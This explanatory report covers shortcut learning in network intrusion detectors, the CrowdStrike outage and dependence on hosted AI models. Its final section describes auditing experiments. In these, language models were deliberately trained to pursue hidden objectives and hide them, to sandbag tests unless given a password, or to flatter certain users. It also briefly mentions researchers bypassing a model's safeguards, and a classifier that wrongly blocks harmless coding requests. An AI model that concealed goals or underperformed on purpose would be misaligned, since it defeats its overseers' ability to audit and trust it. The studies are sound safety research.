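| Model and task | What it relied on | Original result | Result after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that recognises traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs) | Differences in how the recordings were formatted | F1 of 0.955 | 0.398 after changes to the first 128 bytes |
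| Random forest, a collection of decision trees, that recognises 13 attacks | For the Heartbleed attack, connections that stayed open | F1 of 1.0 on Heartbleed | 0 on 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks |
| nPrintML, which recognises attacks from the individual bits of packet headers | Traces of which machine sent the traffic | F1 of 0.999 | 0.282 on traffic from a university campus |
| Kitsune, which flags unusual traffic | The number of packets | Anomaly scores up to 14 during an attack, at most 6.9 for benign traffic | Attack scores fell into the benign range when the attack was slower |

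Trustee reproduced every decision of the VPN model with a decision tree that tested three of the model's 784 input bytes, none of which had anything to do with VPNs. The recordings of ordinary traffic included an Ethernet header, which holds addresses for the local network, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. Without the header, the data that normally follows it appeared earlier in the recording. As a result, byte 49 held a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a network card's address in the other recordings.

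Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes, and the model's accuracy did not change because it could use other shortcuts. A tree can therefore match every answer a model gives on a test set and still leave out most of what the model could use.

The Heartbleed result better illustrates what can go wrong in practice. In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker sends a vulnerable server a message labeled as longer than it is, and the server pads its reply with private data from its memory. Trustee's tree picked out the attacks by the size of the server's largest reply, which looks sensible. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. In the recordings, they found that the attacker had never closed the connection between messages. They staged 1,000 new attacks that did close it, and the random forest missed all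 of them.

The new replies were about as large as the old ones. If they stayed above the tree's threshold, the tree would have caught the attacks that the forest missed. The tree's 0.99 fidelity applied to the original data, and an engineer who used the tree to predict how the forest would handle a new version of the attack would have been wrong.

nPrintML relied partly on a packet's time to live, a counter that the sender's operating system sets and each router reduces by one. In the training data, attacks came from outside the network and benign traffic from inside, so the counter gave away the answer. The model also recognised port scans, in which someone probes a machine for open services, by the absence of a second packet. Most scans on the campus network had a second packet. The model caught few of them, and it caught none of 1,344 attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic.

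Kitsune's developers had tested it on a recording of Mirai, malicious software that takes over connected devices. The attack produced about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic, so Kitsune could detect it by volume alone. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, had already shown that a simple packet count could detect the attack in this recording. They counted the packets in a ten-second window and flagged any count outside the normal range. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 benign packets, this method caught 99.6% of the attack traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Both papers acknowledge that their results do not show that Kitsune is bad at detecting other attacks.

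### How to read a fall in accuracy

The VPN model's drop from 0.955 to 0.398 probably overstates how much it relied on the shortcut. Jacobs and colleagues trained it on intact recordings and tested it on altered ones, and a model may do badly on altered data simply because it was not trained on any. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) warns that such a drop may come from reliance on the altered field, from the mismatch between training and test data, or from both.

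An experiment in *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) suggests that the mismatch between training and test data can matter a great deal. A neural network classified traffic with 93.6% accuracy with internet addresses hidden. When the researchers also hid sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and ports during the test, accuracy fell to 50.2%. After they retrained the network with all these fields hidden, it reached 91.1%, only 2.5 points below its original accuracy. Arp and colleagues found a similar pattern in two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code. Removing unused template code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%, but after retraining the loss was only 6% or 7%.

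Good results after retraining can mislead people too. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed nPrintML's most useful fields and retrained it, until only the optional part of one header was left. The model still scored 0.990. It had probably found new shortcuts, but someone who saw only the score might conclude that it had never needed the old ones.

The Heartbleed and campus tests are the strongest evidence in the paper because they used new traffic. However, the campus test's labels came from Suricata, a conventional intrusion detector, so the researchers may have counted any attacks it missed as benign.

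### How common the problem is

Jacobs and colleagues say their cases do not represent the field, since they could examine only models with public code and data. Researchers have also bypassed commercial antivirus products that use AI, so weaknesses are not limited to academic prototypes.

Arp and colleagues reviewed a broader sample of 30 papers that applied machine learning to security, published over ten years at the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, and every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, training at least partly used information that would not be available in practice. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits. Only 22% of the mistakes were discussed in the text.

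The reviewers found clear shortcuts in 20% of the papers. The true share may be higher, because when a paper included no attempt to explain its model's decisions, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model relied on a shortcut. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the ten mistakes.

Some of the same researchers later turned to language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine mistakes in every paper. Shortcuts were clearly present in about 6% of the papers and likely in another 24%. The review describes language models meant to find vulnerable code that could not distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version. These models got top scores on benchmarks even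 when the code's structure was removed.

The most common mistake was failing to identify the exact model, which 73.6% of the papers did throughout. To see how much this matters, Evertz and colleagues ran one hate-speech detection method on different versions of GPT-4. It caught 82% of the hateful posts with one version and 41% with another. The test used hate speech rather than network traffic, but a utility that rents a language model to sort security alerts could plausibly see a similar change after an update.

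The problem persists in newer datasets. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined 3.6 million traffic records from a test network of connected devices. Excluding one type of attack, 99.5% of the attack records came from a single machine, much like the laptop in the waterworks example. Each type of attack also occurred in its own period of the recording. When they gave one model the timestamps, its F1 score rose from 92.6% to 99.3%.

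How researchers divide the data also matters. They often assign records to training and testing at random, so records from one recording session end up in both. Roy and Minu found that this raised the share of attacks caught by up to 14 percentage points compared with keeping each session in one set. When they gave the models only data on traffic behaviour, such as packet sizes and timing, none caught any DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through what look like ordinary requests for web addresses.

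Roy and Minu also report that one model's score rose from 88.4% to 92.6% after they removed addresses, ports and protocol details. But the scores varied by 6 to 8 points across only three runs, so this gain could be due to chance.

### Explaining a single alarm

Trustee describes a model as a whole, but an analyst looking at one alarm wants to know what set it off. A common method uses Shapley values to divide the alarm score among the features of the connection. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed.

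Suppose a detector looks at two features. Feature A is that the connection comes from a new address, and feature B is that it happens at night. The alarm score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.6 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 0.9 with both. How much A contributes depends on whether B is already there. Adding A to neither raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6, or by 0.5. Adding A to B raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, or by 0.6. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

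A: (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55

B: (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25

The two credits add up to 0.8, which is exactly the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

These numbers explain the score, but they do not show that a new address is a good sign of an attack. If the supplier staged every attack from one unfamiliar laptop, the credit of 0.55 would accurately describe how a bad detector works. An analyst who knows how the supplier collected the data might spot the problem. Anyone else would probably find the explanation reassuring, because intruders often use new addresses.

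The calculation also gets harder with real data. The dataset behind the Heartbleed example has 78 features, which can be present or absent in about 3 × 10²³ combinations, so tools use estimates or other shortcuts. They also need a way to represent an absent feature. Every connection has a source address, for example, so a tool can't just leave the address out and usually substitutes a value from other traffic. This can produce a connection that could not exist, such as one with settings from a different protocol. The detector still scores that connection, and the explanation depends on the score.

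### When explanations disagree

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) show mathematically why impossible traffic is a problem. Two detectors can give identical answers on all traffic that obeys the protocol rules and still get different explanations if the explanation tool also tests them on traffic that breaks those rules.

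They tested this on four intrusion datasets with several explanation methods. One of them, LIME, makes many small changes to a connection, records how the detector responds, and fits a simple formula to the responses. In six of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, standard LIME picked the same top features on every run. When they used a version that keeps the altered connections within the protocol's rules, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell to 0.575, where 1 means the same features every time. Standard LIME had looked perfectly consistent partly because of how it made its changes. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed both the sampling and the rules, so they cannot separate the two effects.

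They also checked whether the features LIME ranked highly were the ones that affected the detector's score. In five of the 12 cases, switching versions reversed the answer. This is a problem for auditors because a setting that is easy to miss could determine whether the tool's explanations pass the test.

Explanation methods also often disagree with each other. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared how they ranked the features, using a measure on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average for each dataset was between 0.26 and 0.31. Many of these comparisons also involved different detectors, which may have relied on different features. But when the researchers applied LIME and SHAP, the standard tool for Shapley values, to the same neural network on one dataset, the result was −0.137, meaning that features one method ranked highly had a slight tendency to rank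 lower with the other.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Agreement between two of the methods exceeded 0.9 on three datasets when El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied their changes. Both methods compared traffic with the same kind of reference example, which probably explains part of the agreement. An operator investigating an incident should at least run an explanation several times and try a second method before recording the explanation's result as the cause of an alarm.

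### Whether explanations help analysts

There is little evidence that explanations lead to better decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how the design of trust signals affects analysts' decisions. Jacobs and colleagues left user studies for later. *PROVEX* (2025), which adds explanations to an intrusion detector's alerts, calls them helpful based on peer feedback and its authors' own analysis. That is a reasonable way to improve a prototype, but it provides very little evidence about whether the explanations help analysts at work.

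*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers in advance. Each participant worked with four types of explanation, on four alerts each, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers measured accuracy, time, mental effort and trust.

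This adds up to 96 decisions for each type of explanation. If participants were right about 80% of the time and the decisions were independent, accuracy would have to differ by about 11 percentage points between two types before a standard test could distinguish the gap from chance. An experiment of this size could therefore detect a large benefit but would probably miss a modest one.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) compares analysts working alone with analysts who get AI support once or repeatedly. The unaided group is essential because comparing explanations only with each other cannot show whether any of them helps. But the support combines Shapley explanations with other guidance, so any improvement may not be due to the explanations.

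*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that the value of explanations depends largely on how well they fit into analysts' work. Explanations often don't match the concepts analysts use, and they can slow down a live investigation. The survey suggests using language models to put them into ordinary words. Analysts judged one such system's explanations more accurate and useful than the original output. Their opinion affects whether they'll use the system, but fluent writing could also make a wrong explanation more convincing.

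A more useful experiment would deliberately include alerts that the AI gets wrong and measure how often analysts overrule it with and without an explanation. An explanation that makes analysts agree with the AI more often will improve their results when the AI is right but worsen them when the AI is wrong.

### Would better test data have been enough?

Researchers could have found many of these faults without an explanation tool. Arp and colleagues exposed the weakness of the Mirai recording by counting packets. Roy and Minu found their shortcuts by inspecting the data and changing the test. A trial on campus traffic would have shown, without a tree, that nPrintML failed there.

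Explaining a model's decisions can also be less informative than comparing it with a simpler model. Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerable code, with a tool that scores the importance of each symbol. The important symbols included brackets and commas, which was suspicious but hard to interpret. They then trained a much simpler model, 18 times smaller, on the same data. At the same rate of false alarms, the simpler model caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker caught 81.8%. This comparison was stronger evidence than the importance scores that VulDeePecker had not learned anything sophisticated about code.

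To get better data, testers have to know what to vary. A Heartbleed attack can be staged in many ways, and Jacobs and colleagues thought of closing the connection because they had seen which features set the attacks apart. The campus trial showed that nPrintML missed port scans, but the tree helped them work out that it was checking for a missing packet, which gives a developer something to fix.

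*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) combines the two approaches. Its researchers collected traffic, trained models, and used Trustee to look for shortcuts before collecting more traffic. The first decision trees relied on time to live, because nearly all the machines producing benign traffic had the same value. After they corrected this, the next trees relied on a different accidental feature. In the third round, the researchers saw no obvious shortcuts, though they accept that closer inspection might find some.

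Operators choosing a detector should probably start by testing it on their own traffic, because failure there is a good reason to reject the product, however good its explanations look. The test would also show how many false alarms to expect, which matters when real attacks are rare. A waterworks could replay attacks on a separate test network while changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the attacking machine, the time of day and the speed. If the alarm disappears when only the machine changes, the engineers have found a shortcut without seeing inside the model. They can also ask the vendor whether it kept recording sessions separate, how a simple method performed on the same data, and whether anyone has tested the detector on a network it wasn't trained on.

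Explanation tools are more useful for deciding what to test next than for approving a product. Jacobs and colleagues say that finding a shortcut is enough to show that a model cannot be trusted, but that failing to find one does not show the model is trustworthy. This is especially important for security because their pruning keeps the branches that handle the most traffic and drops rare cases. An intruder may use one of those rare cases, or somebody may have planted hidden behaviour there.

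## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and dependence on a vendor's updates

Even if an operator tests a security product thoroughly before buying it, the vendor may change it the next day. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its product for detecting attacks on individual computers. The update crashed Windows machines at airlines, hospitals and emergency services in many countries.

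The fault was in a file of detection rules and the program that interpreted it, not in an AI model. Falcon contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the rules as separate from them. The case is still relevant to AI because customers depended on Falcon much as they would on an opaque AI tool. It had deep access to their machines, they could not inspect its workings, and the vendor could change it remotely. A faulty model delivered the same way could also stop those machines, and engineers would probably find the cause harder to identify.

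### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Part of Falcon's sensor, the software installed on each computer, runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. This lets it monitor programs starting and files changing, block malicious ones, and load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. If an ordinary program tries to read memory it shouldn't, Windows can close that program, but the same mistake in kernel code can crash the whole computer.

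CrowdStrike updates its sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, which contain code and AI models. It also sends separate rule files from the cloud so that the sensor can look for new kinds of attack without a code change. CrowdStrike classifies these files as configuration data.

In February 2024, a sensor release added a type of rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass messages to each other. The rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value.

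According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July to gather data on possible new attack techniques. One of the update's two new rules had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of a message of the relevant kind, the interpreter looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read past the end of the list, which crashed the computer.

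The mismatch had survived for five months despite several checks.

| Check | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code |
| 12 automated test cases | All the test rules had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test of the new rule type | The test rule matched any value |
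| First rules released to customers | They also had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Validator for new rule files | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
| Microsoft's certification of sensor releases | It covered the sensor with the rule files that existed at the time |

The validator had the same weakness as a guard that shares a flow meter with the AI it checks. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote rules in a tool based on the definition, and the validator checked the rules against the same definition. Because the definition was wrong about the sensor, a rule could pass the validator and still crash the computer.

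CrowdStrike also failed to release the rules in stages. In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a few machines, waits to see whether they keep working, and then sends it to more. This can catch faults that six other checks have missed, because nobody has to guess in advance what might go wrong.

### 8.5 million computers

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. It attributed the broad effects to CrowdStrike's popularity with enterprises that run critical services. TRT World's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices* (2024) reports grounded flights, broadcasters forced off air, and customers without access to healthcare or banking.

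The number of affected computers is a poor measure of harm. It gives a spare laptop the same weight as a computer in an intensive care unit, and it leaves out people whose own computers worked but whose flight or hospital appointment depended on one that didn't.

The recovery figures have a similar problem, because they include sensors on machines that never crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by the afternoon of 24 July, compared with the week before, and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the second figure is close to a full recovery. A reader can't tell from these percentages how long a typical hospital spent repairing its computers, or whether a small waterworks with one IT technician took longer than a bank with hundreds.

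### What would have prevented it

Someone who inspected the source code could have found the fault at any time after February. The definition listed 21 inputs, the code supplied 20, and the interpreter lacked a bounds check, a standard test that stops a program from reading past the end of a list. The inspector would have needed all of these pieces, because the July rule file looked correct on its own. Access alone would not have been enough, since CrowdStrike's engineers had complete access to the code and still missed the mismatch.

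It would also be wasteful for thousands of customers to inspect the same code. After the outage, CrowdStrike hired two outside software security firms to review it, starting with the parts involved in the crash, and began an independent review of its quality process from development to release. Such outside reviews are more realistic than inspection by every customer, although customers still have to trust a review that the vendor commissioned.

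Testing would have been easier than inspection. A tester without the source code could have loaded the file onto an ordinary Windows computer, used some programs and seen the computer crash. But an outside tester can't protect customers from an update that reaches both at the same time, and Microsoft's certification could not cover a rule file written after the certification.

Customers could have tested the update first if they had controlled when it arrived. A waterworks with a test computer and two control-room computers, for example, could install new rules on the test computer first, on one control-room computer a few hours later, and on the other the next day. The July update would then have crashed only the test computer. The drawback of waiting is that the other machines lack the newest rules for up to a day, which could be serious during a fast-moving attack. In this case the delay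 would probably have done little harm, because the update was meant to collect data on techniques that were only possible threats.

CrowdStrike has since let customers choose where and when to install rule files, and it now releases new rules in stages. Staged releases protect customers who have no time to test updates themselves. If the first stage had contained a representative 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The machines in that first stage would still have crashed, so an operator with some control over when its machines receive updates should keep the most important ones out of the first stage.

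Diversity would have limited the damage too. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. An operator can get similar protection by using security products from two vendors. Suppose each vendor ships an update that crashes its customers' computers in 1% of years. If both control-room computers run the same product, the waterworks loses both of them in 1% of years. If they run different products, and the vendors' mistakes are independent, it loses at least one in

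1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199,

or about 2% of years, but it has bad updates from both vendors in only

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of years, and even then probably not on the same day. The waterworks has roughly doubled its chance of losing a computer and made the loss of both at least 100 times rarer. This is a good bargain if staff can run the plant from one computer. If they need both, a second vendor makes things worse. It also gives one more company privileged access to the control room.

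Services that seem independent may rely on the same supplier. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) describes a power fault at a Google data centre in London on 20 October 2026 that affected 38 services and disrupted the apps of both Revolut and Lloyds. A customer who had opened accounts with both banks in case one failed could have lost access to both.

### Repairs to the sensor and to Windows

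CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within weeks. It added the bounds check on 25 July, and on 27 July its build tools began checking that the number of values matched the definition. It scheduled the release of a corrected sensor for 9 August and a stricter validator for 19 August. Its automated tests now try a specific pattern in every field, and it tests every new rule before release instead of relying on the test of the rule's type.

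The bounds check is probably the most valuable technical fix, because it makes this kind of bad rule much less harmful when one reaches a customer. The other measures reduce the chance that a bad rule will reach a customer at all.

Moving security products out of the kernel would limit the damage from a wider range of mistakes. A faulty rule might then crash the sensor but leave the computer running without protection, which most hospitals would presumably prefer to a crashed computer. In a statement reproduced by Directions on Microsoft (2024), Microsoft said it would continue developing Windows features that reduce the need for kernel access. CrowdStrike said in August 2024 that it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but that significant work remained before a robust security product could work without a kernel driver.

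### The pressure to update faster

Staged releases take time, and vendors are under pressure to move quickly. Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and Apple all had major outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* reports that all four blamed technical faults, not attackers. Microsoft said that a problem from an earlier network upgrade surfaced only after a later change, which resembles CrowdStrike's explanation. Outlook, Teams and other services failed in 74 countries for more than a day. CityNews reported that hospitals and transit agencies in Canada lost email, and a British trade union reported a serious impact on health care.

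US officials attributed the outages to a push to fix vulnerabilities (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays a Guardian story, adds that AI models are finding flaws in code faster than companies can safely fix them. This is plausible, but the organisations' own explanations give it little support. NDTV Profit lists a network change, a flood of data from two sites, a software bug and an internal update, and none of them is described as involving a security patch.

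The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large infrastructure companies, says in a statement carried by Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* that the amount of upgrading under way makes careful testing and staged rollouts especially important. It adds that leaving systems unchanged also carries risks. An operator that reacts to the CrowdStrike outage by refusing updates for months would reduce its exposure to a rare accident but leave a growing number of known weaknesses unfixed.

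### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Operators often rent language models that run on the vendor's computers. The vendor can change or withdraw a hosted model without touching anything the operator owns, though the model can't crash the operator's machines from inside the kernel.

The AI company Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive, which took effect immediately, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both models. Its other models remained available.

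According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. This account comes from Anthropic, which also says the government's letter gave no specific details. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, nearly 19 days after the directive.

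Neither statement mentions harm to an infrastructure operator, and few operators had probably come to depend on a model in three days. The same order could do far more damage to operators that had used a model for two years and reassigned the staff who used to do its work.

Fable 5 also returned with different safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

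Suppose an electricity company had tested Fable 5 on 10 June for writing scripts that sort substation alarms. In July, some of the same requests might go to Opus 4.8, which the company had not tested for this job, so the June results would no longer apply to every answer. If the company's software discarded the notifications of these switches, its audit trail would list the wrong model for some of the scripts. The trail needs to record both the model requested and the model that answered.

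The remedies for the CrowdStrike outage work less well when a hosted model is withdrawn. An operator can rerun a fixed set of test questions every day to detect changes in the model, but this would reveal a withdrawal only after it had happened. A vendor can promise to keep an old version available or to give 90 days' notice, but it can't honour either promise if a government orders it to stop at once. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that AI developers and their customers evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls might have let some customers keep their access in June, but would not have helped an operator whose staff were foreign nationals.

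Having a second vendor's model helps more, provided that the operator tests it before it is needed. But a second American vendor may not protect a European utility, because a broader export order could cover both vendors. The utility could run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers, where no vendor can switch it off. It would then have to secure and maintain the model itself, and might have to accept a weaker one. For many jobs, the cheapest protection is still the ability to work without AI, which the December guidance recommends.

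### Finding out who depends on what

An operator can't prepare for the loss of a supplier it doesn't know it has. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, which describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, says there is limited visibility of where operators use AI and how much they have come to depend on it. The project is developing indicators of how exposed operators are, what makes them fragile and how well they have prepared. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, by the technology trade body techUK, says most British operators buy AI rather than build it. techUK regards the purchase as a good time to check the product, and wants the government to map where operators use AI and who is responsible for it.

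Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a broader argument in *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on 3 December 2026. They point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other. Power grids and telephone networks increasingly use AI, which needs electricity, water, data centres and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore disable an AI service that another utility uses to restore power. A handful of companies also receive most of the investment in AI, a concentration similar to the one among cloud providers that Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned about in 2024.

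They propose that federal and state governments and businesses start applying to AI the practices that engineers already use to make critical systems resilient. They stress acting now because, as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails, and reversing course will become more expensive. They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating cyber threats that the utilities still struggle with.

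The argument about timing fits the CrowdStrike case fairly well. CrowdStrike could add a bounds check in six days because the fault was small and the company's engineers understood it, whereas an operator that has lost the people who know how to run a process without AI could take years to replace them.

Other proposals differ mainly in who should act. The think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading on its cybersecurity. ARI's (2026) criteria include whether existing frameworks adequately manage sector-wide risks and whether the sector would benefit from coordination. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that designation would make federal resources available, but that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce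 and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration for making operational resilience central to AI security policy.

Operators don't have to wait for any of this. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* argues for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on. A waterworks could do this on a small scale by blocking its connection to an AI vendor for one planned shift, with extra staff on hand, and writing down everything that stops. It would still have to ask its other vendors whether their products rely on the same model, because any that do would reach the model through their own connections and keep working during the test.

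## An experiment in auditing a model with and without access to its internals

Operators that rent a language model depend on others to examine its internals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and elsewhere, deliberately gave a model a hidden objective, meaning an aim that shapes its answers without its users knowing. They then tested whether four outside teams could find it. A utility would face a similar problem if its maintenance assistant had learned to favour one manufacturer's pumps.

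### How the model got its objective

Developers often refine a language model by training it to give answers that a second AI model, called a reward model, scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, so the language model can learn to give answers that score well but serve the user badly.

Marks and colleagues created an extreme case of this. They first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also began to exploit flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

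Many of the model's odd behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes, looked harmless. An auditor had to notice them across unrelated tasks and work out what connected them.

### Four teams and three days

The four teams had three days to find the objective and did not know how the model had acquired it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

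The successful teams wrote queries meant to provoke revealing answers, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break up the activity inside a model into features that people may be able to recognise. If a feature responds to text about reward models, for example, a team can search the training data for related material.

This is some evidence for giving auditors more access, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The teams may also have differed in skill.

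The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered. The data may have been unusually helpful, because it included documents that described the flaws in plain words. A real model could learn a bad goal without any document describing it.

The experiment also didn't test how often the teams would accuse a harmless model, because all four investigated a model that had a hidden objective. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that their own later game differs in this respect.

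### Adding innocent models

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. If a utility tested whether an assistant could write attack code for its controllers, a sandbagging model would appear incapable of it.

A red team prepared five versions of a language model. Two were sandbagging, which means they underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. The red team could also add distracting habits to any of them, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models and could compare all five with a weaker model it knew to be harmless.

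In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could query the models and read their internal activity, but not train them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. The blue team relied heavily on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the distracting habits made benign models look suspicious. It also used probes, small programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity, in this case deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms.

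In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by labelling every model as sandbagging.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer can train a model this way before measuring its capabilities, without knowing whether it was sandbagging, but an operator that rents the model usually can't.

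Taylor and colleagues warn that when a hostile team trains models directly, the models may be harder to catch than any that go wrong by accident. But models locked with a password may respond unusually well to retraining. With one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, the experiment can't provide a reliable detection rate.

### AI agents as auditors

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore started using AI agents as auditors, first on the model from the original experiment and then on larger collections of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from documents describing it or from example conversations, and used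 two methods to train the models not to admit to it.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every investigation. If any guess was right, the investigation counted as a success.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Successful investigations |
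|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many samples of the model continuing raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool had supplied | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjustments to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

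The best black-box tools beat every white-box tool. In the three most successful setups, another AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. When the agent used the same techniques without this help, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the researchers had trained the model to behave this way. An auditor at a utility could use the same technique to check whether an assistant treats one supplier's engineers differently.

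But an operator may not be able to use these tools, even though they count as black-box, because a vendor's chat service may not let customers write the start of an answer or bypass the chat format.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but slightly lowered it for models given the stronger training. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. The average success rate for these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

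The agent caused some of these failures. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have used the same evidence more effectively, so the results don't show that white-box access is useless. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that behaviours instilled by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary development.

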